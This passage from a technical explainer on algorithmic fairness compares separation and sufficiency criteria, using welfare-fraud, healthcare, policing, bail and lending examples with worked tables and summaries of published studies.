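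The random sample made it possible to calculate both families of rates. The cases selected by the model gave Lighthouse Reports the true and false positives in each group. The random cases gave each group's share of all 977,730 applicants and its base rate of mistaken claims. Subtracting a group's true positives from its estimated number of mistaken claims gave the false negatives, and the true negatives followed in the same way. (Here Y = 1 means any mistake in the claim, whether or not the parent intended it.)

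The table divides each rate for the group named first by the rate for the group named second.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below / above median income | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

In the last three rows, the group that does worse on one family of metrics does better on the other, as with COMPAS. Among applicants who had made no mistake, people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated. But among people the model flagged, those with a foreign background were more likely to have made a mistake. Women fared worse than men on both comparisons, because the model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men and its flags on women were less often correct. Women in the random sample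 did not make more mistakes than men, so a higher base rate can't explain the difference.

The ratios are large, but they compare very small rates, because the model flagged only about 0.5% of applicants. In the agency's random checks, 20.2% of applications had at least one wrongly paid day. If that share held for all applications, the model could have flagged at most 2.6% of those with a wrongly paid day.

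The agency's own fairness test compared a group's share of flags with its share of true positives and allowed a difference of ten percentage points. This is a lenient version of PPV parity. A group with half the flags and 40% of the true positives would pass, though flags on its members would be correct only two-thirds as often as flags on everyone else. Every group passed this step when Lighthouse Reports ran it on the data. The agency did not dispute the newsroom's analysis, but argued that wrongful selection is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. It later suspended the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

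Amsterdam was far more open about Smart Check, its model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| FDR | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

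The FPR is worse for non-Dutch applicants and the FDR is worse for Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, but the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The FDRs are therefore a poor guide to how often flags would be wrong in normal use. If 7% of each group deserved investigation and the TPRs and FPRs stayed the same, the FDR would be about 89% for Dutch applicants and 91% for non-Dutch ones, so it would be worse for non-Dutch applicants. Even the TPRs and FPRs might differ in normal use, because the city built its training data from past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen those cases by suspicion rather than by outcome.

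The city decided to equalize the last row of the table, the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags. This measure is practical because it requires checking only the flagged people and counting everyone else. It equals the FPR times the share of the group that is innocent, so it is close to the FPR when the base rate is low. At a base rate of 7%, an FPR of 20% would give a share of 18.6%.

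In a test without consequences for applicants, experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged. For applications it did not flag, the label was the caseworkers' own judgment that there was nothing to investigate, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Developers then reweighted the training data until Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of false positives. As the FPR gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants shrank, the FDR gap grew. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. The impossibility proofs show that an imperfect model cannot close both gaps, but a better model could narrow both.

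When the city used the reweighted model on real applications in the summer of 2023, the bias reappeared in the other direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the city shelved it that November.

### Recorded outcomes and true outcomes

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) separates selective labels from two other problems that can mislead an auditor even when no record is missing. One is that the recorded outcome may be only a proxy for the outcome that matters. For example, COMPAS audits use new arrests in place of new crimes, but whether a crime leads to an arrest depends partly on where the police are.

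Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite evidence from Seattle that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. They also cite a study that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that neighborhoods with the same amount of speeding received different numbers of tickets.

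The effect on an audit depends on how the records go wrong. Suppose that the agency's records contain all the fraud in Group 1 but only a random half of the fraud in Group 2, and list the other half as innocent. For the second screen, which really satisfies sufficiency, Group 2's rates would change as follows:

| Group 2, second screen | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 60% | 60% |
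| FPR | 10% | 15.6% |
| PPV | 60% | 30% |
| FOR | 10% | 5% |

Group 1's PPV would still be 60%, so flags would look half as reliable in Group 2. The measured TPR would still be accurate because the recorded fraudsters are a random sample of the real ones. If a flag made discovery more likely, the measured TPR would be too high. For example, it would be 75% if the agency caught every flagged fraudster in Group 2 but only half of the unflagged ones.

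A change that improves a model's predictions of the recorded outcome can even worsen its predictions of the true one. Two people may have the same number of past arrests, though one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if neighborhood has little effect on crime itself, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime. An auditor who had only arrest records would not detect that the predictions of crime had worsened.

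The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for a program of extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for need. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital and had data on both their costs and their health.

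The score was fair in the sense of sufficiency when the outcome was cost, but not when it was illness. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs in the following year, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were.

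Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The choice of outcome made less difference to accuracy. The patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the chronic conditions model.

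Switching from sufficiency to separation would not have solved the problem, because both use Y. An auditor needs some other measure of the outcome, such as the diagnoses and blood tests in this study. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It recommends consulting experts in the field and sometimes running a dedicated experiment.

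### Decisions that change the outcome

A decision may also change the outcome it was meant to anticipate. For example, a student whom a school flags as likely to fail may get a tutor and pass, which makes the flag look like a mistake. Investigating someone, by contrast, doesn't change whether they committed fraud last year.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that perfectly predicts who would fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring always works, but it clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get it. With invented numbers, suppose that 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without help, and that 20 of the 40 flagged boys get a tutor. Those 20 boys pass and count as false positives, so the boys have an FPR of 20/80, or 25%, and a PPV of 50%. The girls have an FPR of zero and a PPV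 of 100%. The model appears to violate both separation and sufficiency, although it correctly predicted how every student would do without a tutor.

The proposed solution is to replace Y with Y⁰, the outcome that would have occurred without the intervention. Both families then have a *counterfactual* version:

- **Counterfactual separation:** D is independent of A given Y⁰. Of the students who would fail without a tutor, the model flags the same share in each group, and likewise for those who would pass.
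- **Counterfactual sufficiency:** Y⁰ is independent of A given D. Of the students whom the model flags, the same share in each group would fail without a tutor, and likewise for those whom it does not flag.

D is still the model's flag, and the tutoring is a separate action that may or may not follow it. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* that unequal base rates cause the same conflict as before, except that the base rates are now those of Y⁰.

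They also show how far observed and counterfactual rates can diverge. In their simulation, 40% of a minority group and 20% of the majority need a tutor. Before the school adopts a model, 60% of the minority students who need a tutor get one, compared with 40% of the majority students who need one. The model then has an observed TPR of 80% and an observed FPR of 10% in both groups. If tutoring always worked, the model would find only 38% of the minority students who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students who do. Most of the students it misses had passed because they had tutors, so the model learned to treat students like them as safe. If the school gave tutors only to the students the model flags, fewer of the minority students who need a tutor would get one than before.

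Adjusting a model to equalize observed rates can therefore create a disparity. Coston and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which one group was more likely to receive treatment. They measured average scores rather than yes-or-no flags, so the false negative figure is how far the average score falls below 1 among people with Y = 1 or Y⁰ = 1.

| False negative figure | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
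|---|---|---|
| Observed, before adjustment | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Counterfactual, before adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Observed, after adjustment | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual, after adjustment | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The adjustment removed a two-point gap in the observed figures but created a six-point gap in the counterfactual ones. The new gap disadvantaged the group that had already received less help.

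Nobody can observe Y⁰ for people who received the intervention, so an auditor has to estimate it. One way is to use the weighting from the start of this section, which counts an untreated person ten times if similar people had a one-in-ten chance of going untreated. Coston and colleagues combine such weights with a model that predicts Y⁰. Their method is *doubly robust*, meaning that it works if either the model behind the weights or the model behind the predictions is correct. The method also assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which nobody can test from the data.

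They applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Y = 1 meant another call about the child within six months. They trained one model to predict the risk if nobody investigated. Its predictions seemed poorly calibrated by race when compared with what actually happened, because Black families were more likely to have been investigated and the investigations had lowered their risk. The predictions were well calibrated for both races when compared with the estimates of Y⁰.

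### How many people each rate rests on

The uncertainty in a rate depends on the number of people in its denominator, not on the size of the whole audit. For a rate r measured on n randomly sampled people, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). If the 1,000 people in Group 2 are a random sample of a larger population, the first screen's rates have these margins:

| Group 2, first screen | People | Estimate | Margin |
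|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 200 guilty | 80% | ± 5.5 points |
| FPR | 800 innocent | 20% | ± 2.8 points |
| PPV | 320 flagged | 50% | ± 5.5 points |
| FOR | 680 cleared | 5.9% | ± 1.8 points |

The difference between two groups' rates is less certain than either rate. Group 1's TPR is estimated from 500 guilty people, and the margin of error on the difference between the two TPRs is 6.6 points. An audit of this size that found identical TPRs could not rule out a real gap of six points.

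Weighting corrects the distortion in a sample, but it can't supply data on people nobody checked. Suppose the agency verifies everyone flagged in Group 2 and a random 10% of those cleared. The sample then includes 68 cleared people, each counted ten times, and about 4 of them are guilty. The estimated TPR would be 89% if the sample happened to include 2 guilty cleared people and 73% if it included 6. The estimated FPR would only change from 19.5% to 20.5%, because nearly all the cleared people are innocent. To estimate the TPR for these 1,000 people to within about five points, the agency would have to check roughly 330 of the 680 it cleared.

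The Swedish audit has the same weak point. Its random sample included about 460 men. If 20% of them had made mistakes, the margin of error on that base rate would be 3.7 percentage points. That is nearly a fifth of the 20% used to calculate the TPR, but less than a twentieth of the 80% used to calculate the FPR. The audit also used the sample to estimate that men made up 43.94% of all applicants, with a margin of three points. That uncertainty alone could put the ratio of women's to men's selection rates anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7. Lighthouse Reports tested the gaps it found by resampling the data 10,000 times and counting how often the difference changed direction.

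## Setting thresholds under each criterion

In most yes-or-no screens, a model estimates each person's risk and the agency flags everyone whose score is above a chosen threshold. If the scores satisfy separation, the resulting decisions always do too, so TPR and FPR are equal across groups. But scores that satisfy sufficiency usually don't lead to decisions with equal PPV and FOR across groups.

### What survives the cut

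A score satisfies separation if guilty people's scores have the same distribution in every group, and innocent people's scores do too. Whatever threshold the agency picks, the share of guilty people who score above it is then the same in each group, and so is the share of innocent people who do. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that this holds for any decision computed from the score alone, not just for thresholds.

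The corresponding property for sufficiency is calibration within groups, where a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of guilt in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) explains that applying a threshold to such a score generally breaks sufficiency, even if every score is the person's true probability.

Suppose the welfare agency has a calibrated score for 1,000 people in each of two new groups, A and B:

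| Score | People in Group A | People in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 |

The agency sets a threshold of 0.5 and flags 400 people in each group. Since the score is calibrated, adding up the scores of the flagged people gives the expected number of guilty people among them:

PPV in Group A = (100 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.9) / 400 = 82.5%

PPV in Group B = (300 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.9) / 400 = 67.5%

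The FOR is 10% in both groups, because everyone the agency cleared has a score of 0.1. But the PPVs are 15 points apart. Because the scores are calibrated, a group's PPV is the average score of its flagged members. That average depends on how many of them have each score, which calibration doesn't determine.

If a calibrated score has only two values, with the threshold between them, there is no spread on either side and the decision satisfies sufficiency. That is why the second screen could have PPV and FOR parity and also serve as a calibrated score of 0.6 or 0.1. A score with many values can pass a parity test at one threshold and fail it at another. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, trained their own model on ProPublica's COMPAS data and compared Caucasian with non-Caucasian defendants at three thresholds:

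| Threshold | PPV, Caucasian | PPV, non-Caucasian | FOR, Caucasian | FOR, non-Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 42% | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 65% | 68% | 30% | 34% |
| 0.85 | 92% | 92% | 38% | 46% |

Each threshold is the best one for some view of how bad false positives are relative to false negatives. A threshold of 0.85, for instance, suits someone who penalizes a false positive ten times as heavily as a false negative. At that threshold the PPVs match and the FORs are eight points apart, while at 0.15 the FORs match and the PPVs differ. An auditor who finds PPV parity at one threshold therefore can't assume that it will hold if the court moves the threshold.

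### Infra-marginality and hit rates

The error rates in the example also differ. At the threshold of 0.5, the FPR is 11.5% in Group A (70 of 610 innocent people) and 19.4% in Group B (130 of 670). The TPR is 84.6% in Group A and 81.8% in Group B. An auditor could report a disparity from either family of metrics, even though the agency treated everyone with the same risk the same way.

Group B has the higher FPR even though its base rate is lower (33% compared with 39%), because it has more people with a score of 0.6, and two in five people with that score are innocent.

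Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. The marginal cases are the people whose risk just reaches the threshold. If an agency holds one group to a stricter standard, the marginal cases in that group will be less risky than those in other groups. But the PPV and the FPR also count everyone far above the threshold, and how many such people there are depends on how risk is distributed in the group.

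Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that group differences in FPR and PPV are ambiguous. A higher FPR in one group may mean that the group faces a lower threshold, or only that it has a higher base rate. A lower PPV may mean a lower threshold or a lower base rate. Better predictions reduce the problem because they push risks toward 0 and 1. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that more accurate classifiers show less infra-marginality, within a margin.

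The problem is older than machine learning. A well-known case is the *hit-rate test* for bias in police searches, where the hit rate is the share of searches that find contraband. If D = 1 means that officers searched a driver and Y = 1 means that the driver was carrying contraband, the hit rate is the PPV. The reasoning behind the test is that if searches of one group succeed less often, officers must be searching that group on weaker evidence.

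Suppose the people in Groups A and B are drivers, and the score is the probability that each is carrying contraband. Officers search every driver who scores above 50%. The hit rate is 82.5% for Group A and 67.5% for Group B, so the test would indicate bias against Group B, even though the officers used the same standard for both groups.

The test can also miss real bias. Suppose officers search all 400 drivers in Group A who have more than a 50% chance of carrying contraband, but in Group B they search only the 100 drivers at 90% and a random 33 of the 300 at 60%. The hit rate is 82.5% in both groups, even though officers search every driver at 60% in Group A and only about one in nine of them in Group B.

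*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) cites Ayres, who warns that tests comparing average outcomes can mislead in this way and that researchers should compare outcomes at the threshold instead. When officers use one standard, the least suspicious drivers they search are carrying contraband 60% of the time in both groups, so a test at the threshold correctly finds no difference. But the researcher has to know which searches were at the threshold, which is much harder to determine when an officer acted on a hunch than when a model recorded a score for every driver.

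### The case for one risk threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that an agency should estimate each person's risk as well as it can and apply one threshold to everyone. They group the measures favored by ProPublica and those favored by Northpointe as "classification parity" and reject both, so their argument doesn't support either side of the COMPAS dispute.

They derive the threshold from costs and benefits. In a simple model of bail, detaining a defendant has a cost *c*, whatever the defendant would have done. If the defendant would have committed a crime, detention also prevents it, which has a benefit *b*. For a defendant with risk *r*, the expected benefit is r × b, so detention is worthwhile when

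r × b > c, or r > c / b.

If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as detaining someone does harm, the threshold is a 25% risk of violent crime. Any other rule that detained as many people would release some defendants who are riskier than others it detained. By switching to a single threshold, a court could prevent the same amount of crime while detaining fewer people.

Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated how FPR parity would change this threshold in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offense. Equalizing the FPRs with the smallest loss would replace the 25% threshold with one of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The paper assigns the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but the two figures are apparently swapped. Black defendants have the higher FPR at a common threshold, so equalizing the rates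 requires a higher threshold for them, and the accompanying discussion also treats the white threshold as too strict.

With the swapped figures corrected, the court would detain white defendants with risks between 17% and 25%, for whom detention does more harm than good, and release Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can hurt both groups, because victims of violent crime often belong to the same community as the offender. Black defendants in the 25% to 31% range would probably disagree, since they would avoid jail. The argument is about the total effect on each community, and it depends on the assumed values of *b* and *c*.

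They also found that a court could reach FPR parity by making its predictions worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger pools and gave everyone in a pool the average score. Fewer Black defendants then scored above 25%, and their FPR fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The Black defendants whom the court still detained would not have been the riskiest.

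Calibration alone doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation, so the fairness of a single threshold depends on the risk estimates behind it. If the welfare agency gave everyone in Group B a score of 0.33, the group's base rate, the score would still be calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 would exempt the whole group from investigation. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such scores to redlining, in which banks denied loans to whole neighborhoods. A bank that scored applicants by zip code alone could turn away creditworthy Black applicants with a calibrated score.

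Using the same risk threshold for everyone may also require different cut-offs on a published score for different groups. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single cut-off would hold women to a stricter standard.

The main reply to the common-threshold position is that mistakes don't harm everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and cite Huq's suggestion that detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one. If detention did 50% more harm for one group, the formula would raise that group's threshold from 25% to 37.5%. This is a good argument for different thresholds, but not for equal error rates, because thresholds that reflect these harms would equalize the FPRs only by coincidence.

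The agency also has to estimate risk from recorded outcomes, and arrests can overstate the risk of people in heavily policed neighborhoods. Those people would then reach a common threshold for estimated risk at a lower real risk than other people would. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe biased outcome data as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They think it is less serious for violent crime than for drug offenses, because the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix that victims report.

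In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) put less weight on any single rule and more on the consequences of each policy. In college admissions, for example, people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that a college should address this trade-off directly, because imposing a formal fairness criterion can leave it with a class that is both less prepared and less diverse. Formal criteria have still attracted legislators. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that a bill proposed in Idaho in 2019, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

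### Enforcing separation

An agency that decides on separation anyway can get it from almost any existing score, without retraining the model. The standard method comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro. It uses the *ROC curve*, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. Each group has its own curve, and each threshold is a point on it. The method has three steps:

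1. Draw the ROC curve for each group. The agency can reach any point on the curve with a threshold, and any point between the curve and the diagonal by choosing at random between thresholds.
2. Find the points that lie on or under every group's curve. These are the combinations of TPR and FPR that the agency can achieve in all groups at once.
3. Among these points, choose the one with the lowest total cost of errors.

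The agency usually has to randomize some decisions to achieve full separation, which is parity in both TPR and FPR. If the groups' ROC curves coincide, it can instead set a threshold for each group that reaches the same point on the curve. Separate thresholds are also enough if the agency wants only TPR parity and the score is fine-grained, because it can then find a threshold in each group that gives the TPR it has chosen.

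In the example, Group B's curve lies below Group A's at every FPR between about 2% and 100%, because more of its members have the ambiguous score of 0.6. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best shared point is the one Group B already has, with a TPR of 81.8% and an FPR of 19.4%. The agency's decisions about Group B stay the same, and its decisions about Group A get worse. To move Group A to that point, the agency clears about 20 of its 400 high scorers at random and flags about 58 of its 600 members with a score of 0.1. The number of innocent people flagged in Group A rises from 70 to 118, and the number of guilty people missed rises from 60 to 71.

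Hardt and colleagues argue that separation gives an agency a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts least well, because that group limits its performance. Whether a real agency would do so or simply accept more errors is an empirical question. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that the FPRs can differ even when the data are equally good for both groups, as the similar AUCs in Broward County suggest. In that case, better data on the group with the higher FPR might not close the gap unless the agency's predictions became close to perfect.

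Penn and Patty describe this kind of randomized adjustment as a standard tool for equalizing error rates, often used as a first step before other changes. The decision-maker must know each person's group when making the decision, so an agency barred from considering race could not use it to equalize error rates between races.

An agency could also satisfy separation only partially. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) studies how much utility the agency would give up at each degree of separation. It measures utility as the information the prediction gives about the outcome, and the violation of separation as the information the prediction gives about the group once the outcome is known.

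Xu proves that if the agency may randomize between predictors, the curve of best possible utility against violation is concave. As the agency moves toward separation, each equal reduction in violation therefore lowers the best possible utility by at least as much as the one before. Xu also shows that the agency can get as close as it likes to any point on the curve by mixing only two predictors.

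Requiring separation doesn't always make predictions worse, since a perfect predictor satisfies it. Xu gives conditions under which it must, chiefly that the rest of the data give no information about a person's group beyond what the outcome gives. Under those conditions, a predictor that satisfies separation can't do better than the best predictor that ignores the group. Knowing that someone belongs to the group with a 50% base rate would improve the welfare agency's predictions, but the agency could not use that fact without violating separation.

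### Enforcing sufficiency

Researchers took longer to work out how to make decisions that satisfy sufficiency. One approach, which Benger and Ligett attribute to Canetti and colleagues (2019), is to let the algorithm abstain from some decisions. In the example, the agency could flag people with a score of 0.9, clear those with a score of 0.1 and refer those with a score of 0.6 to caseworkers. The PPV would be 90% and the FOR 10% in both groups. But the algorithm would abstain on 30% of Group B and only 10% of Group A, and caseworkers would still have to decide those cases. If they flagged all of them, the PPV would again be 82.5% for Group A and 67.5% for Group B.

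Baumann and colleagues prove that when an algorithm has to decide every case under PPV parity alone, the best rule gives each group its own threshold. Sometimes the threshold is an upper limit, and the decision-maker selects the people *below* it.

Their example is a bank that gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default. (Here D = 1 means that the bank grants the loan and Y = 1 that the borrower repays.) Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to anyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. For a given PPV, its total profit is

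(7 × PPV − 3 × (1 − PPV)) × number of loans.

Once the bank has fixed a PPV at which loans are profitable, it wants to make as many loans as it can. Suppose the PPV has to be exactly 56%. In a group where 39% of people would repay, the bank starts with the best applicants and works downward until the PPV falls to 56%. In a group where 60% would repay, lending to everyone gives a PPV of 60%, which is too high. The bank can make the most loans at 56% by lending to everyone except the best applicants.

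In one simulation, the group with the higher repayment rate has 2,000 people and the other has 20,000. The bank's best policy is to lend to members of the larger group with at least a 37% chance of repaying. In the smaller group, it lends only to people with at most an 84% chance and turns away the applicants most likely to repay. Refusing them costs the bank less than raising the larger group's threshold further.

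When the two groups are the same size, the bank uses ordinary thresholds, requiring a 44% chance of repayment from the group with the lower repayment rate and only 8% from the other. PPV parity therefore makes loans harder to get for the group that was already worse off. The best rules for TPR parity and FPR parity can also set different thresholds for each group, but they never favor the applicants least likely to repay over those most likely to.

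Similarly, in the COMPAS data, when missed reoffenders carried the heavier penalty, the best way to achieve PPV parity was to detain non-Caucasian defendants with a risk above 5% and Caucasian defendants with a risk above 27%. Without the constraint, the threshold was 15% for everyone.

Full sufficiency requires FOR parity as well as PPV parity, and separate thresholds for each group can rarely achieve both. Baumann and colleagues prove that when scores are continuous, the best rule that achieves both is unfair within every group except one, because it selects some people over others in the same group who have better scores.

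Their solution assumes that scores take every value from 0 to 1. Benger and Ligett (2026) give an exact method for scores with a limited number of values, such as the ten levels of COMPAS. They represent each possible rule for one group as a point on a graph, with the PPV on one axis and the FOR on the other, and work out which points the agency can reach:

- For any selection rate, flagging the highest scores first gives the highest PPV and the lowest FOR. If the agency can flag only some of the people at the last score level, it chooses among them at random. These rules form the outer edge of the region.
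- The agency can weaken any rule by replacing some of its decisions with a lottery that flags people at the same overall rate. As the lottery's share grows, the point moves in a straight line toward the base rate, where the PPV and the FOR are equal and a flag means nothing. Every point on that line is therefore within reach, except for rules that flag everyone or no one.

Each group has its own region, and a rule satisfies sufficiency if both groups are at the same point. The agency therefore has to choose a point where the regions overlap. Benger and Ligett prove that the rule with the lowest loss from errors is on the edge of this overlap, and their algorithm follows the edge piece by piece until it finds the best point.

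In the example, flagging everyone with a score above 0.5 gives Group A a PPV of 82.5% and Group B a PPV of 67.5%, with an FOR of 10% in both groups. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best PPV and FOR that the groups can share are Group B's. The agency can bring Group A to those values by also flagging about 104 of the group's 600 people with a score of 0.1, chosen at random, about 94 of whom are innocent.

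The table compares the rules with the fewest wrong decisions under each constraint. Each cell gives Group A first.

| Rule | Flagged | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR | Wrong decisions (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 400 / 400 | 84.6% / 81.8% | 11.5% / 19.4% | 82.5% / 67.5% | 10% / 10% | 320 |
| PPV parity | 400 / 133 | 84.6% / 33.3% | 11.5% / 3.5% | 82.5% / 82.5% | 10% / 25.4% | 373 |
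| Separation | 437 / 400 | 81.8% / 81.8% | 19.4% / 19.4% | 72.9% / 67.5% | 12.6% / 10% | 379 |
| Sufficiency | 504 / 400 | 87.3% / 81.8% | 26.9% / 19.4% | 67.5% / 67.5% | 10% / 10% | 403 |

The best rule under PPV parity is the one used by the biased officers who passed the hit-rate test. It flags everyone with a score of 0.6 in Group A but only one in nine people with that score in Group B, where it misses two-thirds of the guilty. Sufficiency prevents this by also requiring equal FORs, but in this example it leads to more wrong decisions than the other criteria. With other score distributions, separation could lead to more wrong decisions than sufficiency.

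Benger and Ligett tested their method on three real datasets, and the loss of accuracy was small in each:

| Data and groups | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, sufficiency | PPV, unconstrained | FOR, unconstrained | Shared PPV and FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit scores, white / Black | 88.2% | 86.8% | 91% / 79% | 20% / 13% | 91% and 23% |
| COMPAS, white / Black | 66.3% | 65.6% | 66% / 68% | 33% / 36% | 64% and 33% |
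| Income in California, men / women | 81.9% | 81.7% | 80% / 76% | 17% / 14% | About 78% and 15% |

Although the losses are small, the new rule makes refusals less accurate in both groups. In the FICO data, Y = 1 means that the borrower did not default, so the FOR is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. The new rule raises it from 20% for white applicants and 13% for Black applicants to 23% for both. The rule for Black applicants is a simple threshold, but no threshold produces the required rates for white applicants, so the bank would have to approve some white applicants ahead of others with better scores.

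In the COMPAS data, the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency flags every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more. This cut-off is lower than the unconstrained rule's, so it would flag more Black defendants. The nearest simple cut-off for white defendants is 6. These figures are only illustrative, because Benger and Ligett gave each score the rearrest rate of Black and white defendants combined and treated the result as calibrated for both groups.

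The income data are a better test of how the method works in practice, because the researchers had to train and calibrate the model themselves. When they repeated this over 100 random splits of the data, the average gap in PPV between men and women fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in FOR fell from 3.3 to 0.4. Some gap remains because the scores are never perfectly calibrated for new people. Benger and Ligett prove that each gap is at most twice the largest calibration error, and in their tests the gaps were usually much smaller than that.

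Many rules satisfy sufficiency, and the same algorithm can find the one that violates separation least. That rule may be a better choice for an agency that cares about both criteria. In the FICO data it was 86.6% accurate, 0.2 points below the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency. In the COMPAS data it was 65.3% accurate, 0.4 points below the most accurate such rule.

The method becomes harder to use with more groups, because a single pair of PPV and FOR has to lie in every group's region. The overlap between regions can only shrink as the agency adds groups, and it may disappear. Rules that flag everyone in one group and nobody in another may still formally satisfy sufficiency, but they use no information about a person except the group. For such cases, Benger and Ligett suggest that future work look for rules that minimize the differences in PPV and FOR instead of eliminating them.

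## Arguments for putting one question first

An agency that can enforce either separation or sufficiency still needs a reason to choose one. Psychologists argued about which to prefer fifty years ago, when American colleges and employers wanted to know how to use ability tests fairly. Lawyers and philosophers have returned to the question since the COMPAS dispute.

### The testing debate of the 1970s

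In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that selection is fair if applicants who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. This is TPR parity, where D = 1 means that a college admits an applicant and Y = 1 means that the applicant would succeed there. In the same year Robert Linn described a rival condition, PPV parity, under which selected applicants have the same chance of success in every group.

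Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick objected in 1976 that TPR parity and PPV parity each have an equally plausible converse. If applicants who would succeed should have equal chances of admission across groups, then applicants who would fail should presumably have equal chances of rejection, which is TNR parity. And if admitted applicants should be equally likely to succeed, rejected applicants should be equally likely to fail, which is NPV parity.

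A college can satisfy both original conditions and violate both converses. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and that 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2 would succeed:

| | Admitted, would succeed | Admitted, would fail | Rejected, would succeed | Rejected, would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Group 2 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 720 |

In both groups, the college admits 60% of the applicants who would succeed, and 60% of those it admits succeed. But in Group 1 it rejects 60% of the applicants who would fail, and 60% of those it rejects would have failed. In Group 2, both rejection figures are 90%.

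Petersen and Novick concluded that a college should decide how much it values each of the four results and select applicants accordingly. The same reasoning is behind a common risk threshold.

Separation and sufficiency each combine a condition with its converse, so the objection doesn't apply to them in its original form. It still applies to anyone who defends only one of the two conditions. Robert Long makes a similar point in *Fairness in machine learning*, asking why equal FPRs should matter more than equal FNRs. He adds that achieving both is typically impossible, but that is too strong, because an agency can usually equalize both rates by randomizing some decisions.

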